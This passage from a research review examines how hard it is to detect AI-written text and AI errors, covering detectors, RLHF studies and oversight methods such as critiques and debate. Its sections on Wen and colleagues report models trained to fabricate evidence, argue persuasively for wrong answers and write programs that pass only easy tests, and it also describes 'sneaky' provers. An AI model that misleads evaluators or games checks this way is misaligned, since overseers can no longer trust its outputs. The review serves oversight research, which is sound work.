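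Reporting the best judge's score has a different problem, which is that a judge can come first by luck. In each version of their test, Clark and colleagues had 130 workers judge five passages each. If all 130 had guessed, about four would have got a perfect score. The same effect appears among the experts. The one who did best on the first batch, with 98%, did worst on the second, with 75%, and averaged 85% over the last four. To measure what the best judge can do, an experimenter has to choose that judge on one set of texts and report their score on another.

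These summaries measure different things. An average shows what a typical member of the group would notice. The result from a best judge chosen in advance shows whether the evidence can be found at all, and a panel's result shows what an organisation could achieve if it paid for several skilled readers.

### Machines as judges

Software can detect evidence that ordinary readers miss. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 1,126 human judges were right 57% of the time about image captions and 53% of the time about single-word associations, with no significant difference by education. Simple trained classifiers did much better. Classifiers learn from labelled answers, which provide feedback that human judges usually lack.

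In Kalashnikova and colleagues' study, the two automatic detectors were right 88% of the time and people 59%. Assuming balanced errors, these accuracies convert as before (*d*′²/2) to about 2.8 nats of evidence per text for the detectors and 0.1 for people. This implies a slowdown factor of at least 27 for these readers, a minimum because the detectors weren't ideal judges either. That figure is within the range of 8 to 55 calculated from the two-minute chats.

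But the same calculation gives about 4 nats per article for Russell and colleagues' experts on the Claude batch, and less than 0.01 for the non-experts on the GPT-4o batch, which can't be distinguished from zero. These figures suggest that the slowdown factor, a constant in Barnett and Besiroglu's theory, can be hundreds of times larger for some readers than for others.

Machine judges vary widely too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave 72 language models the same simple instructions and the same 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. GPT-5.2, from 2025, scored 75%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94%. Across 61 of the models, accuracy correlated strongly with general capability (0.94). Since the documents were the same, the higher scores came from better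 judges.

The best models now match specialised detectors. On a larger collection, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. Light editing is harder to detect. Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in only 81% of texts where a model had written up or polished a person's ideas. Machine judgement also costs much less than human judgement. Desai and colleagues estimate that checking a thousand documents costs $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. At Russell and colleagues' rates, a panel of five people would cost about $14,000 for the same number.

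Detectors also miss more AI writing when the model imitates a real author. *AI detectors rarely flag human writing* (Jaeho Lee, Epoch AI, July 2026) tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages of about 500 words. When three recent models wrote from a short, plain prompt, the detectors missed at most 1% of passages. When the models had to imitate a real author's style from five sample passages, the detectors missed 10%, 11% and 18%. They missed between 24% and 29% of imitated scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, which slightly raised the miss rates for Pangram and GPTZero.

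### A skill that has no unit and goes out of date

Unlike time and pay, expertise has no standard unit. Job titles are an unreliable measure of it, as the lecturers and surgeons show, and so are years of using AI. Pay is unreliable too, since Russell and colleagues' experts earned only about $15 to $30 an hour, although most people recruited for the role didn't qualify. A more useful measure might be the number of labelled examples a newcomer needs to reach a stated accuracy. For example, Milička and colleagues' participants reached around 75% accuracy on GPT-4o's Czech after 17 pairs with feedback, in a task where they could compare two texts directly.

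Such a figure would hold only for the model that wrote the examples. The expert who fell from 98% to 75% had never used Claude and didn't know which words it overused. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, describes surface signs as increasingly short-lived, because newer versions of a model or simple edits often remove them. It identified AI stories almost as well from plot and structure alone as it did with surface signs included, and plot and structure are harder to change. AI stories tend to state their themes openly and link causes and effects neatly. Readers who notice these habits may keep their skill longer than readers who look for overused words such as "testament".

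Further training of a model can also remove most of the difference between expert and lay judges. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) asked judges to compare the quality of human and AI writing, not to identify which was which. Judges trained in creative writing preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time, 38.7 percentage points more often than lay judges did. After the researchers fine-tuned the AI on particular authors' books, both groups preferred its writing, and the gap shrank to 6.7 points.

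Even the best machine judges are better at identifying older models. Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026. It could still usually tell that the 2026 texts were AI-written, so the failure came from outdated knowledge of particular models.

It is unclear whether experienced readers can still recognise text written by the models of 2026. Russell and colleagues' experts judged text from 2024 models, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* leaves open whether Amazon reviewers who accuse books of being AI-written are recognising something real. Desai and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that experienced readers still can, because a single document evidently contains plenty of information about whether AI wrote it. The models' explanations also point to clues a person could look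 for, such as hedged claims and openly stated morals. But Desai and colleagues compared the models with detectors, not human readers, and people may understand a clue but find it too faint to use.

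## Finding wrong answers under a time limit

Studies of flaw detection ask judges to decide whether a model's text is right. In studies of origin judgements, experimenters already know which texts came from a model, but here they need an independent way of knowing which answers are wrong. They may use an answer key from people who had unlimited time, run a program through a large set of tests, or plant the flaws themselves. The judges don't have this help and usually work under a time limit.

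### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

The best-known study of this kind is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It tested how well people could check a model's outputs before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a text predictor into an assistant. In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

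In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model was right, and a correct judgement doubled their pay from $1.50 to $3. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem, and they could write and run their own tests. The answer key for the reading questions came from three to five people with no time limit, and the programs were checked against 34 tests on average.

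Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programs, the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the students, who in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple.

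| Task and source of the reward | Change in outputs approved | Judges' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at either task. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on items that both versions of a model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from the trained model failing on harder items. The judges didn't know which version they were checking.

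The first row is the most striking because judges who flipped a coin would have been wrong only 50% of the time. If about half of the model's answers were right both before and after training, the figures also imply that judges approved roughly ten points fewer of the right answers. They had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more trusting.

Students spent 3% longer on a program from the trained model than on one from the untrained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but their false acceptance rate rose by more than half. The readers used the full three minutes in both cases, so their times couldn't have differed.

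### Rewarding whatever passes a hurried check

Before training, the reading model often revealed that it was arguing for a wrong answer, for instance by defending one answer at first and the other by the end. After training, its arguments were consistent. It picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, or made up evidence that judges found more convincing than what it had made up before. In one case it invented statistics about open-access publishing, and a judge cited them as a reason to agree.

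After training, the programming model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, instead of failing the first as they usually had before. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students gave up on reading them and relied on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the student rejected it because it failed the first test they wrote.

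Training can teach a model to mislead judges even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and hurried judges approve 70% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, or 57.5% overall. Training could raise overall approval to 67.5% by making 90% of the answers right. It could also reach 67.5% without correcting any answers, if the wrong ones became persuasive enough for judges to approve 65% of them. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will favour persuasion wherever persuasion is easier to learn than the task.

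This is a serious problem for anyone who scores a model's capability by how much time and effort people need to detect its errors. An evaluator who ranked models by how rarely hurried judges caught their mistakes would have recorded large progress in all three of Wen and colleagues' experiments.

Made-up references are an example of the same mechanism. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the references to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that developers skip this laborious step when they collect preferences. Training can also change a model's wording. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. The experiment counted misleading language but didn't measure whether people could find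 the errors.

### A failed replication

Faults in the training may explain much of the result for reading questions. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the passages to less than a tenth of their average length. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the right answer, it answered no in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not determine whether its answers were right.

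Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer model, whole passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy remained close to chance. They repeated only one of the three experiments and ran no tests with people, so nobody knows how often hurried judges would approve the 28% of answers that were still wrong.

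The critique casts less doubt on the programming result. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense programs. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

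In their reply, Wen and colleagues argue that many companies also shorten texts in training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article. The comparison is weak because their own judges had the passage and three minutes to search it, while the reward models had no passage at all.

The human results are still valid as measurements. Forty-five people approved more wrong outputs from models that were no better at the task, which shows that a model's errors can become harder to detect without the model improving. The results don't show how often ordinary training causes this. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters each, and are now old. All the judges on a task had similar skills and the same few minutes.

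### Correct solutions that people can't follow

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and judges approved those models' wrong outputs far less often. Rewarding right answers instead of approval may therefore help, though Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that rewarding right answers alone can also make a model's work harder to check.

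Researchers trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for the final answer, regardless of whether anyone could read its solutions. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible.

To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training. The final analysis covered 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance. According to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimised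 ones. They also took longer over the solutions they judged correctly. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model itself couldn't solve reliably, where a check matters most.

Some of this decline may have occurred because people didn't finish reading the solutions. According to the instructions, they might not have time to read everything and should then guess from what they had read. A 45-second limit leaves more of a long solution unread than of a short one, even if every line is clear.

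Kirchner and colleagues' remedy is a training game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the computation. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are right. The prover is then rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be right, but these must be correct when it plays the helpful role and incorrect when it plays the sneaky role. The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds, so the same trick is unlikely to work again. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every wrong solution that a similar model could produce.

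The flaws became smaller as the game went on. In a late solution, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons. The right result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough. All the later steps follow correctly from the mistake, so a reader who doesn't redo that division will find nothing wrong.

After several rounds, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's. The helpful prover had gained about half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The method also requires an answer key during training and a verifier of a suitable size. Training became unstable when the verifier had a tenth of the usual computation, and the verifier did not improve from round to round when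 it had as much computation as the prover.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver is trained only to be correct, and a translator rewrites its solution to be easy to check, keeping the same final answer. With small open models, the solver was correct 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their own version of the older method. They acknowledge that the older method may have done badly partly because the model had no room to reason before writing its proof.

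The translator therefore avoids the loss of accuracy, at least on this test, but Kim and Lee didn't ask people to check the translations. The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so about 43% of the translations supported a wrong answer. If tidy writing makes those mistakes easier to believe, the translations could be pleasant to read and still fail as a safeguard.

### Fewer errors that are harder to see

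Errors can also become harder to detect because a better model no longer makes the easy ones. Pang, Ye and colleagues (*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, 2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures. They distinguish obvious errors, such as calling a cloudy sky clear, from elusive ones, such as calling a boat wooden when the material is hard to make out. To sort the errors, they had five volunteers judge each item within 20 seconds. An error counted as obvious if at least four of the five caught it. It counted as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the volunteers typically needed more than 12 seconds.

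Training for accuracy alone helped more with obvious errors than with elusive ones. One model's error rate fell from 47% to 19% on questions about obvious errors and from 67% to 43% on questions about elusive ones, so elusive errors made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

Pang and colleagues also tried a reward that penalizes a wrong answer more if people find that question hard to judge. If only one volunteer in five was right, the penalty is four times as large as if four in five were. Ten people then looked at wrong sentences from picture descriptions, 100 from each version of the model, without knowing which version each came from.

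| Version of the model | Right answers on test questions | Errors people detected | Mean judging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 61% | 70% | 12.4 seconds |
| Rewarded for accuracy only | 77% | 60% | 13.2 seconds |
| Penalised more for errors that are hard to see | 79% | 77% | 11.8 seconds |

The most accurate version made the errors that were easiest to detect. Between the first two rows, accuracy rose and errors became harder to detect. Between the last two, accuracy rose slightly and errors became much easier to detect. With Wen and colleagues' models, errors became harder to detect while accuracy hardly changed. So the difficulty of finding a model's errors isn't a reliable guide to its ability.

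Judging time was again a weak signal. It rose by 6% between the first two rows, while the share of errors that people missed rose by a third, from 30% to 40%.

Errors can become harder to spot without more of them getting through. If the descriptions were wrong as often as the answers to the test questions, about 12% of the first version's outputs would contain an error that people miss, compared with 9% for the second version and 5% for the third. Someone who relies on the model would care most about this combined figure, which can't be worked out from the detection rate or the judging time alone. The estimate is rough because it combines two different tests.

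### Planted flaws

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI judge is wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons and recorded how far they agreed. Dong and colleagues had changed some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these changes were suitable for the analysis. The participants knew that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

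Participants caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Larger errors were easier to catch, with detection rates of 29%, 41% and 55% for changes of two, three and four points. Participants caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

These conditions were favourable because the participants had already watched and scored the videos, and Dong and colleagues had removed planted errors that nobody could identify without outside knowledge. One biology video contained an unplanned error of this kind. It placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, but this happens before meiosis begins. The AI system found the mistake, but all 12 participants accepted the explanation in their first round, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

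Noticing an error also didn't lead people to act on it. Participants changed their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI score was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was correct. An evaluator who counted only corrections would have concluded that participants could hardly tell good advice from bad.

A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a system's own mistakes, so the 44% doesn't apply directly to other work. Researchers can reduce this problem by using errors that specialists have marked in advance. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides a collection of annotated errors for research on oversight.

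Another approach is to plant the falsehood in the question. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots about events and documents that didn't exist. Google's Gemini described the results of an "AI & Democracy Summit" that never took place, and cited credible sources on related subjects. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. This effect is plausible but wasn't measured, because there were only three evaluators and the tasks and scoring forms changed together from round to round.

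### Would more time have helped?

None of these studies gave judges different time limits for the same outputs, so they don't show how many errors the judges missed because they were rushed.

More time would almost certainly have helped with Wen and colleagues' reading questions. A 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so a person can read only about a fifth of it in three minutes. The answer key came from people without a time limit, which shows that careful readers could find the right answers. More time would also help with school mathematics, since anyone who can do the division in the paint problem can find the mistake with a pencil and another minute.

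Time helps much less when the judge lacks knowledge. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. They had to find the answers themselves, which is usually harder than checking an answer that comes with an explanation, but their results make it unlikely that another ten minutes would make a layperson a competent judge of such work. By late 2025, the best models answered more than 90% of a selected subset of 198 of these questions correctly, so few people could now check the models' answers by working out their own.

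Wen and colleagues' programming task is the hardest to interpret. After ten minutes, students had approved 29.6% of the untrained model's wrong programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. If a student who hasn't yet found the flaw is equally likely to find it in any given minute, students would need 16 to 17 minutes to bring the false acceptance rate for the trained model's programs down to 29.6%. After half an hour, it would be about 11%. On that assumption, training made checking take about 65% longer, and an organisation could compensate by paying for the extra time.

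Alternatively, students given more time might have kept writing the simple tests that the programs had learned to pass. The rate might then have stayed near 48% even after an hour, and only a different way of checking would have lowered it. Both possibilities predict the same result at ten minutes, so a study with a single time limit can't distinguish them. An experimenter could test them by randomly assigning students 10, 20 or 40 minutes with the same programs, much as Kamali and colleagues did with pictures and time limits measured in seconds.

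## Whether AI help reduces the effort of checking

A judge who can't find a flaw alone might find it with help from another AI system, or another copy of the same one, that reads the output and points out possible errors. The judge then only has to decide whether each error is real. Unlike legibility training, which makes the output itself easier to check, this help changes only the judge's task. The time needed to find a flaw then depends on the helper as well as on the output and the judge.

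### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for AI helpers depends on the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) write, "Recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them." They argue that someone who couldn't write a program may still be able to find a bug in it, and that someone who couldn't find the bug may be able to confirm it once a helper has pointed it out.

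They compare this to a distinction in complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. P is the class of yes-or-no problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, but most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. One of Saunders and colleagues' test tasks is a standard example. The solver is given a logical formula made of many short clauses and has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. With nine variables there are 512 combinations to try, and each extra variable doubles the number. Checking one combination takes only one pass through the clauses. Checking a critique that names a violated clause is easier still, because the judge needs to look at only that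 clause.

The same example shows where the claim fails. One violated clause proves a proposed solution wrong, but there is no known proof of similar length that a formula has no solution. One failing input likewise proves that a program has a bug, but passing on one input doesn't rule out bugs elsewhere. A judge can therefore confirm a real flaw with little effort, but may have to check everything before approving an output or dismissing a false alarm. Checking for omissions also takes a lot of effort, since a reader has to know the whole source to notice what a summary leaves out.

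The theory also assumes a checker who never makes mistakes and already understands the problem, but people can be fooled and may lack the knowledge a check requires. Finally, the claim is about the same person producing and checking the work. When a model writes a program in seconds and a reviewer spends an hour on it, checking takes far longer than producing, even if the reviewer would have needed a day to write the program. This problem mostly disappears when software can check every step of a proof, but few outputs come in that form.

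### Written critiques

Saunders and colleagues ran an early test of this kind of help. They asked paid labellers to list every flaw they could find in summaries that answered questions about a text of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Some labellers worked alone, and others also saw up to eight critiques written by a model. A model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the rest, including some with a planted flaw meant to be hard to detect.

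Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the help of critiques. They had no time limit, and the critiques hardly changed how long they spent on each summary, so the time spent per planted flaw found fell by about 40%. Measuring only the time per summary, which didn't fall, would have missed this benefit.

Labellers might have accepted whatever the model suggested, so Saunders and colleagues had the writers of the misleading summaries check the critiques. The writers judged 71% of the critiques made with help to be valid, and 73% of those made without it, so the extra critiques that labellers made with help were about as sound as the others. Better models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better at criticising their own work. They still seemed able to detect some flaws that their critiques left out, and the critiques can't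 help a judge find those flaws.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a critic from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in model-written programs, and other contractors reviewed the programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. The critic caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. On programs whose bugs came from a model rather than a contractor, reviewers who started from the critic's comments wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone, though no more complete than the critic's own.

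The critic also invented bugs more often than people did, and reviewers who worked with it fell in between. Critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, because a longer list is more likely to include a real bug. Reviewers commonly deleted some of the critic's comments, so they spent time on false leads. An invented bug may take longer to dismiss than a real one takes to confirm, for the reason given above. The 50-minute median doesn't show how much of a review goes to false leads, but a critic that raises four problems, three of them imaginary, could easily take more time than it saves.

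McAleese and colleagues also ran their critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that the first had rated flawless. The gap is partly due to the critic having selected the answers in the first group, and may also be partly due to confident complaints being persuasive.

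### Debates about a story

If one helper can mislead a judge, a second could point out the first one's mistakes. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. They extended the analogy with complexity theory to debate. A judge with limited computing time can verify answers to NP problems from a single adviser, but perfect debaters could lead the same judge to the right answer on problems in the much larger class PSPACE, because the judge has to examine only the final point on which they disagree.

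The first experiments with people were disappointing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 words. Depending on the condition, workers could consult the story alone, the story with short quotations supporting each answer, or the story with those quotations and an argument for each answer. Professional writers, not AI systems, wrote the arguments.

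The quotations made workers more accurate and reduced their median time from 69 to 54 seconds. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further, and the median time was 57 seconds. Time pressure doesn't seem to explain this, because giving people 60, 90 or 120 seconds made almost no difference in pilot tests.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) then added counter-arguments, raised the time limit to five minutes and kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges. In the pilot, the better judges typically spent 73 seconds on the arguments and another 56 on the counter-arguments. In the main experiment, the selected judges were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and about 72% when they also had arguments and counter-arguments, which is not a significant difference.

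Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a much better result with AI debaters and judges who couldn't read the story. Their 21 human judges, selected from 30 after training, were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help and 78% after questioning a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

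The two sets of results are compatible because the unaided judges had different information. Parrish and colleagues' judges had the story and the best quotations from it, while Khan and colleagues' judges had only the question and two answers. Much of the gain over the 60% accuracy of Khan and colleagues' unaided judges could therefore come from the information in the debate, including the quotations. Their comparison of debate with a single adviser is better evidence for the effect of having an opponent, since they limited both kinds of transcript to 900 words. It suggests that an opponent raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.

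Debate might also save much of the reading time. People who could read the whole story scored 89% on hard questions like these. At ordinary reading speed, a story of this length takes about 20 minutes and a 900-word debate about four. Judges might therefore have reached nearly the same accuracy in a fifth of the time, though only on questions that a few quotations can settle.

### Debates with judges who already have a view

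People often already have an opinion about the claims they judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Among those whose views matched the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after an AI debate, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a session with a single AI adviser that may have been arguing for the wrong side.

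Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared debate with a single adviser on little-known scientific and technological developments, using Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser. Their five experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after advice from a single adviser.

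The rise is statistically significant, but accuracy after the debate is modest. The percentages imply about 92 judges, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%, so the judges may have done no better than guessing. The two groups also started ten points apart. Judges who began below chance would have improved even if the debate had only made them unsure enough to guess.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether more human effort helps. Combining several judges' post-debate votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy and took no extra time from the judges. In another experiment, small groups discussed the question for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

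### Critiques of critiques

A critique can be wrong, and judging it may require expertise that the judge lacks. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025; a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied RLHF) proposed adding further levels of critique. At the first level, a critic compares two answers and gives a verdict. At the second, someone compares two such critiques, and at the third, two critiques of critiques. They hypothesized that each level is easier than the one below, much as a manager can assess two conflicting reports without redoing the work.

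In the first test, 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators, did the work at every level themselves. On 64 questions from a Chinese university English exam, their accuracy rose from 49% when answering to 58%, 61% and 67% at the three levels of critique. The average time fell from 18.4 minutes to 17.0, 15.8 and 14.2. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 94%, while the time stayed between 14 and 15.5 minutes.

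Those times leave out the work done at the lower levels. A third-level verdict in English requires two answers, two critiques, two critiques of critiques and the verdict, which add up to about 117 minutes. Wen, Lou and colleagues allow for this by comparing each level with a majority vote that takes about the same total effort. The third level scored 67.2% in English, against 63.3% for the best such vote, and 93.8% in mathematics, against 91.2%. The differences are only two or three questions out of 64, so most of the improvement came from using more labour.

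When AI does the lower levels, people spend effort only on the last step. The same annotators judged the work of two Qwen models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, on questions that most of the annotators found too difficult. Each cell in the table gives human accuracy and average time in minutes. The last column gives the accuracy of the AI critiques of critiques that people judged at the third level.

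| Task and model | Answering alone | First level | Second level | Third level | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 44%, 23.2 | 53%, 22.9 | 56%, 23.9 | 55%, 16.6 | 51% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 44%, 23.2 | 69%, 25.4 | 70%, 21.3 | 66%, 22.9 | 64% |
| English, 7B | 34%, 22.4 | 59%, 17.6 | 67%, 18.1 | 64%, 16.5 | 65% |
| English, 72B | 34%, 22.4 | 67%, 16.6 | 64%, 15.5 | 72%, 16.9 | 68% |

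People did much better with AI critiques than alone, and in English they were also faster. But most of the gain came with the first level, and in three of the four cases people were less accurate at the third level than at the second. Each figure is based on about 64 judgements, so none of the changes after the first level is reliable. At the third level, people scored at most four points higher than the AI critiques they were shown, and in one case slightly lower. Copying the AI's verdict in a few seconds would have worked nearly as well as spending 17 minutes on it.

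### When people rely on the helper too much

Copying an AI helper's answer does no harm when the answer is right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when it is wrong. The team, at Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters.

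They then had ten separate groups of about 72 people rate sentences from the low-confidence part of the collection. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict together were right on about 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71% for the unaided group. On the sentences it had judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than the unaided group. The two effects largely cancelled out, so average accuracy did not improve significantly.

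Only showing raters the search results and quotations, without reasoning or a verdict, raised overall accuracy significantly. These raters were right 79% of the time where the fact-checker was right and 64% where it was wrong, compared with 71% and 62% for unaided raters. This matches Parrish and colleagues' finding that quotations helped and arguments didn't. Quotations save the judge a search, but the judge still has to decide. Two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor harmed the raters, who may have ignored them because there was so much to read.

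The benefit disappeared in a later wave, when the accuracy of unaided raters from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped, and the full output with confidence scores made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but raters also worked more slowly. They completed about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave, while those in the last wave, with and without help, averaged 13. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from taking more care.

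The largest saving came from choosing which sentences people should check. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict wherever it was confident and sent only the 280 doubtful sentences, 15% of the total, to people who had its quotations. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, higher than the fact-checker or people achieved alone. They chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences, so this figure may be slightly too high. The method also depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong, because nobody would check its confident verdicts.

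### Separating the helper from the output

The time a person takes to check an output with AI help depends on both the output and the helper. If that time falls from one year to the next, the outputs may have become easier to check, the helper may have improved, or people may have stopped checking. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs outputs whose correctness is known, a record of whether the helper was right about each one, and a randomly chosen group that judges the same outputs without help. The following invented example has 100 outputs, half of them wrong, and a helper that judges 80 of the 100 correctly.

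| Output | Helper | Outputs | Judges right alone | Judges right with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Approves it | 40 | 80% in 10 minutes | 95% in 4 minutes |
| Right | Invents a flaw | 10 | 70% in 10 minutes | 50% in 14 minutes |
| Wrong | Finds the flaw | 40 | 60% in 10 minutes | 90% in 5 minutes |
| Wrong | Approves it | 10 | 50% in 10 minutes | 20% in 4 minutes |

On average, AI help raises accuracy from 68% to 81% and cuts checking time from 10 minutes to 5.4. The false acceptance rate falls from 42% to 24% overall, but it rises from 50% to 80% for the wrong outputs that the AI helper misses.

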